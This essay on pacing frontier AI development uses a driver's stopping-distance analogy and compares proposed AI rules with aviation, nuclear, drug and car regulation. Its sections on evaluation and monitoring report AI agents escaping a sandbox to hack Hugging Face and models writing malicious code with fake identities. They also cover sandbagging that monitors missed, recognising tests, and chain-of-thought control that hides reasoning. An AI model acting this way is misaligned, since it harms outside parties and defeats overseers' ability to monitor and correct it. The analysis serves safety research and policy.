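The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. In January 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.4, 3.6 or 6.7 over a delay of eight months.

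A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. Models do worse on messier work. The difficulty of a task is based on how long it took skilled people who were new to it, as a recent hire would be.

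The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one early version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the other times were estimates. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

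More recent evidence suggests that development has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor, they would grow nearly 12-fold over eight months instead of 3.6-fold. This is conjecture, since the index and the time horizon use different scales.

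In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, which has released less.

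Both sets of measurements may be right, but for different kinds of work. Like METR's tasks, breaking into a computer system has a clear goal and a clear sign of success, so the faster rates are a reasonable guide to that danger. Naam's slower rates are probably a better guide to dangers that require an AI to deal with people and institutions.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essays from September and November 2026 mainly propose to raise D. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting the training of models. Amodei cites the acceleration of AI research and an incident in July in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* describes how the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems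 of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would raise their scores.

The incident did little damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. That range is roughly an estimate of sight distance, measured in time from the first clear warning. If companies and governments needed eight months to respond, they would be ready for a takeover that came after 12 months but not for one that came after 6.

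The speed limit in the November essay is a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which prevents a runaway reaction while letting the reactor keep working.

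METR found that Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, in August to September and in September to October, according to The Indian Express. A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would probably be longer than most of the gaps between models like these, but a 14-day wait would not. Older models could keep helping with research in the meantime, so even the longer wait would only limit the speed gained from the newest model. It would also give people time to study that model and so see further ahead.

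Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but suggested a weaker measure. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This could reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little about the acceleration METR measured, because the models responsible for it had not been released.

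Others consider pacing too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In the formula, if a system's dangerous abilities become detectable only once they are catastrophic, M is 1 and no speed is slow enough. Amodei must believe that warnings come earlier than that, at least with good testing. A speed limit also requires someone able to enforce it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory testing and auditing but doubts that either would have real force, and adds that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised.

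### Slowing now in order to brake later

Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In November 2026, Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety, that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, Christiano's advice is that AI development should probably slow down immediately and stay slow until companies and governments have the security, oversight and risk management they would need to stop development at a more dangerous moment.

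Christiano worries that an AI company may be unable to stop safely once its systems are very powerful. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes his argument that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the techniques for building it, because the leading laboratories' security is too weak. Zvi adds that the company would then be in a close race with a thief even less able to proceed safely. Christiano also doubts that present methods of risk assessment would detect problems in time.

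A car's brakes deliver roughly the same force at 30 mph as at 60, but in Christiano's account, stopping AI development becomes harder as AI becomes more powerful, because the model is more worth stealing and each week of delay costs its owner more. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, which would reduce visibility. If he is right, T rises and M falls while D shrinks, and the safety of a pace today is no evidence that the same pace will be safe next year.

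Someone could accept all this and still think it is too early to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan read the letter as a call to make it possible to slow down. They want the United States to take inexpensive steps now to prepare in case the risks prove serious, while staying cautious about giving up the benefits of faster progress.

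The choice between Fist and Khan's position and Christiano's depends on whether the brakes can be ready before dangerous systems arrive. If better security and government oversight need two years and dangerous systems are five years away, it makes sense to build the brakes at full speed. If dangerous systems may arrive within one year, only slowing down leaves enough time. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, but also says that no model or comparable past event can give a reliable number. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably prefer Fist and Khan's approach.

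### Thresholds in company policies

A fixed waiting period resembles an ordinary speed limit. The safe-speed rule is closer to policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which AI companies adopt stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. Amodei now wants similar legislation. His proposal doesn't specify the thresholds, but a qualified agency would set them and could block a more capable model until safety had improved to match.

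Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). They are like drivers who each decide for themselves how far they can see.

Under this arrangement, a company may pass a threshold without acknowledging it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' November report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders cannot fully check either conclusion because Anthropic redacted METR's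 more detailed estimates, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster.

AI companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and used the time for security work and more tests. But Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas the safe-speed rule still applies to a driver when others are speeding.

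### Where the arithmetic strains

AI capability has no unit that stays constant as a metre does. A rise in the time horizon from one minute to two counts as one doubling, and so does a rise from five hours to ten, but nobody knows whether they add the same amount of danger. An index of benchmark scores also has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, so a model with double the score is not twice as capable. Without a proper unit, nobody can measure M, so the formula can show only the direction of each remedy's effect. It cannot give a safe speed for AI as the stopping-distance equation does for a car.

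Progress is also uneven. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Hacking, biological weapons and deception may therefore each have a different doubling time, delay and margin, so a single limit on general progress could be too loose for one and too strict for another.

Some dangers may have better remedies than slowing the AI industry. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asks Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, whether a pause would be justified if AI talked random high school students through making smallpox in a trial. Narayanan would rather screen orders for the necessary materials and regards pausing AI as one of the least effective responses. Better screening would raise M without better tests, because a model would need greater abilities to do the same harm. Narayanan accepts that some kind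 of pause could be warranted if the evidence were compelling and the pause would actually keep the capability from attackers.

The formula also assumes steady growth. Ohio's courts excuse a driver when something suddenly appears in the car's path, since no reasonable speed would have allowed for it. Narayanan expects AI's dangers to develop gradually enough to give warning, partly because researchers can choose to look for weaker versions of them. Cotra fears that companies will use AI mainly for their own research, so outsiders will see little until the systems are very powerful. She asked what Narayanan would think if internal data showed companies rapidly handing broad decisions to AI, and he said it would substantially change his views. METR's November study provided some of the access Cotra had in mind. It found rapid acceleration, but human researchers remained in control, so the findings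 only partly meet the condition they discussed.

A pause helps only if people use it to see or brake better. Suppose all development stops for six months and then resumes with the same tests, the same security and the same doubling time. T, D and M are unchanged, so the danger comes six months later. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 proposals for a pause, which came when researchers could learn little from existing models about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

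Diario TI reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The security work addresses the weakness that worries Christiano most, but the number of problems fixed does not show how many remain or whether a determined government could still steal the model.

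## How much AI developers can see of the risks

Premise 2 is that frontier AI developers cannot see the hazards of their work in time. Whether this is true depends on what they are trying to see. Developers need to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, what it is doing now on the company's own computers, and what the next model will do. They use different methods to answer these questions, and some work much better than others.

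Maike Osborne, a professor at Oxford, worries that people's ability to measure AI systems is falling behind their ability to build them. According to the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Maike Osborne*, Osborne thinks capable observers disagree about what today's models can do because there is too little evidence to settle the question. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The comparison with flying fits this concern, because a pilot in cloud can fly safely on instruments alone if the instruments are good.

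### What a model can do

Developers learn what a model can do mainly through evaluations, which are tests of its abilities or tendencies. If a model breaks into a test computer, they know that it can, but they learn much less if it fails, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt or better supporting software.

Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

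Barnett and Thiergart think testing could in principle work for misuse by people. Testers only need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, and they may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that neither testers nor attackers had found.

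Developers now accept much of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, calls evaluation results a lower bound on what the model may be able to do. Models now pass many more tests of dangerous capabilities than they did in 2024. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, and Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The lack of an upper bound matters when a company says that a model falls short of a threshold. OpenAI says this about Astra's ability to improve AI and about the highest level of biological danger.

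The result of a test can also depend on how the company scores refusals. One of OpenAI's biological tests has 60 questions about the practical know-how a weapon maker would need, and its warning level is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and applied the stricter safeguards.

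A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that this could happen, and OpenAI has since tested it. Its researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They also told it to avoid detection. A monitoring system that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

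Some AI models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. One testing company, EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using unpublished software flaws. It would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that researchers reviewed 445 older benchmarks and found that many had unclear definitions or poor analytical methods.

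Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, rather than the weeks they used to get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, for example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while carrying out practical tasks. More time would probably raise the lower bound, though it would not give anyone an upper bound.

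### What a model tends to do

A model that can sabotage its developers' work won't necessarily do so. To test whether it would, researchers use honeypots, which are situations where a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A model that does no harm in a honeypot may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the trap. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can expose bad tendencies but can never provide robust evidence of good ones.

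Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has become common enough to measure. Apollo found signs of it in 41.1% of samples of the reasoning Astra wrote out before answering, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But because Astra so often recognised the tests and the testers had so little time, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's tendencies.

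*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that benchmarks cannot capture how models "perform for the test", and that oversight should work by inquiry instead. OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI systems, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new last step. Astra's replies received 34 flags for conduct a user would strongly object to, and Sol's received 73.

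Even here, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that Astra really behaves better at coding work, but it cannot rule out that a model noticed the test and wrote nothing about it.

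Results also vary widely from one test to another. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a very hard task would attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute tested much the same tendency in a different simulation, where Astra was given a hacking challenge with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it wrote malicious code as a contribution to other people's software and created fake identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

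OpenAI's figure of 0% alone would have badly misled readers about the other setting. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The institute's result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the testers do not yet know how much this affected its actions.

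The institute had already seen such conduct outside a simulation. During one of its own tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. An investigation it published in October 2026 replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were in a test. The replay alone cannot show whether they are less inclined to attack or better at detecting tests. The investigation also found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, so it would be unsafe to assume that a model attacks only targets it treats as fake.

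### What models are doing inside the company

AI companies use new models for their own work, often long before the public hears of them. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) call this internal, often private development a serious threat to society. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, where Stix works, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests.

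The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test at OpenAI. The company had switched off some safeguards on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure their full hacking abilities. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the AI agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for one another and went looking for answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found it.

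News reports disagree about how many agents were in the group. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* refers to two agents, but two is the number of models, and one model can run many agents at once. The table follows the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
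|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of an internal service | It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
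| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, which had taken place mainly from 11 to 13 July | It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity in its own systems | It began to stop the tests |
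| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and made its role public the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models had carried out the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

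The incident supports premise 2 in an unexpected way. OpenAI had several warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in, but the people who received them did not realise how serious they were. This is more like a driver carrying on after a passenger mentions a shape in the road than like driving without headlights. Clear rules about who must be told of a warning and who can stop a test might have helped, but better tests would not have helped much.

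OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read models' chains of thought, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour.

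OpenAI now monitors every training run and test in which its more capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive the most urgent alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

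### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of this monitoring relies on models continuing to write down what they are doing. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

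Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models questions with instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. One of Astra's chains of thought described a sunlit desk and a mug while the model answered a history question correctly, so a monitor reading that text would have learned nothing about how Astra reached the answer.

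In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less than usual, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, caught all of them. Obvious attacks therefore remain visible, but a model that quietly does poor safety research might do nothing that looks suspicious.

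The essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Astra's design may speed this up, because it passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the network, so more of the work can happen where developers can't see it. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But the safety experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

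People outside the companies see less than the developers do. Outside testers depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the company, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that public data on AI research done by AI consists mostly of benchmark scores, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. METR's November study of Anthropic's internal data supplied some of the missing information for one company.

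### What the next model will do

Safety policies are often based on the assumption that a weak form of a dangerous ability will appear before the strong form, so developers can test for the weak form and prepare before they train anything more powerful. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The strong form may follow the weak one before the next test, or a single improvement in training may produce both at once. A better way of using an existing model can have the same effect, as with GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%.

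The trends in METR's measurements have allowed rough but useful forecasts of general progress. But a forecast that the next model will handle tasks twice as long doesn't show whether it can escape from a particular test environment. OpenAI had checked the environment it used in July and believed it was secure, but the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

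To test a model's hacking abilities safely, a developer needs a container strong enough to withstand them, but the developer runs the test to find out what those abilities are. The developer can build in a large margin of safety, as OpenAI has since tried to do, but still has to guess the test's result to decide how large the margin should be. Chan doubts that tighter containers will solve the problem for long, because it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builder.

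Developers can foresee that they may soon be less able to detect risks. OpenAI writes that if future models become harder to monitor at the same rate as Astra did, it would probably soon be much less confident that its present systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse the change, and says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It has not yet said what the limit is. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further in this direction, other companies might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

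### Hazards that developers did see

Developers have nevertheless found serious hazards before release. On 7 August, nearly four weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

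Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. The pause shows that a warning can lead to action. It is less convincing as evidence of foresight, because some of the urgency came from the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had failed to foresee, and because a company can withdraw a written commitment like the one that required OpenAI to pause. Axios reports that Anthropic dropped a comparable promise in February 2026.

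Published risk reports are further evidence that developers can see some of the risks. Most of the unflattering facts about Astra in this section, including the sandbagging results and the decline in monitoring, come from OpenAI's own system card. Such reports can still be wrong, as METR found with Anthropic's August report.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers a way to detect hazards that the model never mentions. OpenAI uses a simple form of it, in which detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. This could avoid Barnett and Thiergart's objection to methods that judge a model only by its behaviour. But OpenAI's August announcement does not report how much misconduct the detectors miss, and in September its system card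 said that OpenAI was still investigating monitoring of internal activity as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

### Dim headlights of unknown range

Developers test their monitors by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether the monitors detect it, much as one can measure a headlight's reach by backing away from an object on the road until it disappears. OpenAI did this in several experiments with Astra. Besides the planted target, OpenAI asked Astra to solve long maths problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. But when Astra deliberately did badly on the test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI's regular monitoring detected almost nothing.

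These experiments show that the range varies greatly between hazards. Developers can see blatant attacks well if they are watching, but can barely see deliberate underperformance. They have no range at all for hazards that nobody has thought to plant. A model told to hide something may also behave differently from one that hides it for its own reasons.

"No headlights" is therefore wrong as a general description. It is closest to true for the specific abilities of future models and for what outsiders can see of a company that does not let them in. It is false for Astra's hacking skills, which OpenAI detected in time to delay the release. "Dim headlights of unknown range" better describes what developers know about a model's tendencies and about the upper limit of its abilities. But that phrase does not account for what happened in July, when OpenAI's staff received warnings and let the tests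 continue.

For the safe-speed rule, not knowing how far the headlights reach is a worse problem than having dim ones, because a driver can work out a safe speed for a known range of 30 m but not for an unknown range. The evidence thus supports a weaker version of premise 2, that developers cannot show that they would see the hazards of their work in time. Premise 1 then has to cover an operator who does not know whether the stopping distance is short enough, as well as one who knows that it is too long. Most people would also tell a driver who does not know the headlights' range to slow down, at least until someone had tested them.

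## Proving safety before operation: aircraft, reactors, medicines and cars

AI developers cannot yet show that they would detect the hazards of their work in time. In some industries they would not be allowed to operate, because the law requires a company to show first that its product is safe enough. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and drug companies work under such rules, but American carmakers mostly do not.

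### Numerical targets for aircraft and reactors

The best-known target comes from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

This limit applies to each kind of failure separately. According to aviation regulators' guidance, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted system faults in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

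Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour through test flights. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from parts whose reliability they can measure. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion, provided that the failures are independent. A shared cause, such as an explosion that cuts all three lines, would invalidate the calculation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

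Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. Under the DO-178 standard, developers of aircraft software trace every requirement through to the code and the tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified this way. But the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in 2018 and 2019 met its specification, which was itself dangerous. A general-purpose AI model has no complete specification to check it against.

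For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. It is based on a 1986 goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risks of accidental death and cancer. Core damage need not harm the public if the containment building holds, so large early releases of radioactive material have a stricter benchmark of about one per 100,000 reactor-years.

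Koessler and colleagues say that the commission uses such figures to decide which safety measures are adequate. It doesn't grant a licence simply because a plant's estimate falls below the benchmark. British regulators set two limits on the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. A risk above 10⁻⁴ a year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

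### Medicines and cars

Drug regulators ask for evidence from trials that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They set no numerical limit on harm, because a risk that is acceptable for a cancer drug would be unacceptable for a headache pill. In the United States, a company typically gives a new drug to 20 to 100 people in phase 1, mainly to check its safety and dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000. Amodei puts the usual time from start to finish at seven or eight years.

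According to the US Food and Drug Administration, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three. Many of the others fail because they don't work, not because they are dangerous. But all of them had looked promising enough for a company to pay for human trials, which suggests that a developer's confidence in its product is weak evidence that the product is safe or effective.

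Drug trials have limits too, because they can miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

Unlike aircraft, reactors and medicines, cars can be sold in the United States without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues safety standards, such as a requirement that a car be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. The agency later buys some cars to test and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it, and can check that the factory keeps building cars to the approved design.

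| Product | What the maker has to show | Who decides before sale or operation |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The design meets airworthiness standards, including limits on catastrophic failures | Aviation regulator |
| Reactor | The plant meets detailed safety rules | Nuclear regulator |
| Medicine | Trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks | Medicines regulator |
| Car in the EU | The type meets technical standards | National approval authority |
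| Car in the US | The car meets federal standards | The manufacturer |

Regulating AI like aircraft would therefore differ from regulating it like cars, although Amodei names cars, aeroplanes and drugs together. Under aircraft rules, a developer would have to wait for a regulator's decision before releasing a model, whereas under American car rules it would sign a declaration and release the model, and the government would intervene if something went wrong.

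The American system also depends on having standards to certify against. A carmaker can generally add a new feature without permission if no federal standard covers it, as happened with several driver-assistance systems. Hardly any such standards exist for frontier AI. If a legislature copied the car system today, developers would have almost nothing to certify, and the main safeguards would be recalls and lawsuits.

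### Permission to run a test

Regulators in these industries also oversee products that are not yet on sale. The FAA issues experimental certificates for aircraft under development, and test pilots normally have to fly them over open water or thinly populated land. A private company in the United States cannot start up even a small test reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or authorisation from the Department of Energy. Kairos Power, for example, needed a permit in 2023 to build a demonstration reactor in Tennessee that would generate no electricity. Drug companies have to submit their plans to the Food and Drug Administration and normally wait 30 days before giving a new drug to the first volunteer.

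Some car testing also requires a permit. A company must get one from California's Department of Motor Vehicles before testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads, even though no federal agency has to approve an ordinary new car.

These permits are a precedent for rules on AI that a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules for experimental aircraft, reactor research, new drugs and several other hazardous products. They focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm could spread. The rules they found often restrict access, require risk assessments, and make companies give safety information to the authorities.

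Stix and colleagues want AI companies to adopt similar measures before using a highly advanced model internally. A company would test the model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It would also limit which staff could use the model, set up a board to oversee such decisions, and share its findings with selected government agencies. The proposals are for companies, so they would not by themselves create a licence.

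The practice of confining test flights to empty airspace is a relevant precedent for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late. A rule like the one for test flights would have required OpenAI to show that its test environment was isolated before switching off the safeguards. OpenAI believed the environment was isolated, so a permit would have helped only if the regulator had examined it more closely than OpenAI did.

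Requiring a permit for every AI experiment would be impractical because researchers run so many of them. Under American pesticide law, companies generally need an experimental permit only for field trials on more than 10 acres. An AI rule could likewise cover only models above some level of computing power or ability, or only tests with the safeguards off.

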